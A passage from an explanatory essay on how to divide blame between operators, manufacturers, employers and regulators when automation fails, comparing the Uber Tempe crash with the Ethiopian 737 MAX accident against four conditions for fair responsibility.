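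The identifiable-person argument is also incomplete. It justifies holding Vasquez to her duty, but punishing her did not correct the staffing, the unused cameras or the one-second delay. The driver's fault also need not reduce the employer's. An employer that has drivers monitor alone for hours can predict that some will lose attention, though not which ones. It can be fully at fault for accepting that risk, while the driver is at fault for what she did with her phone.

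### When responsibility is fair

Safety managers sometimes use a "substitution test", in which they ask whether other people with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same. If most would have missed the error too, punishing one of them is unlikely to prevent the next accident. The test can fail in a badly run company, where a bad practice may be common. It works better alongside four conditions that a designer can check before anyone is hurt.

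The operator needs to know what the assistant is doing and what it can't do. The King Air pilots' manual left out some of this information, but The Air Current judged that people would almost certainly still have blamed the pilots if the automatic landing had gone wrong.

The operator needs enough time to step in. The designer should measure how long that takes by testing people who are busy and not expecting an error. The operator also needs regular training that includes wrong actions by the assistant, and an override that doesn't leave her worse off for using it.

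| Condition | Uber driver, Tempe | Ethiopian Airlines pilots, 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She could see the road, but the alert came too late to help | Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, and false warnings obscured the problem |
| Time | Probably enough, if she was watching | A few minutes, with several alarms |
| Training | Trained for the job, but rarely checked while doing it | No required simulator practice with this failure |
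| Working override | Brake and steering worked | The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser out of position |

On these conditions, it is fair to hold Vasquez responsible for part of the result. The case against the Ethiopian pilots is much weaker, although they could have reduced thrust and trimmed further before using the switches. It would be hard to blame at all the drivers in the 2018 test-track study who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

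When a condition is missing, the responsibility belongs with whoever could have supplied it. The manufacturer is usually responsible for information and a working override, and the airline or other employer is responsible for training and enough staff. The regulator shares responsibility if it approved a human role that tests had already shown to be unrealistic. An inquiry can determine who was responsible only if the recorder stores what the assistant proposed and displayed, when it acted, and what the operator pressed. Without such a record, investigators may have to infer what the automation was doing, as they did after the Strasbourg crash.
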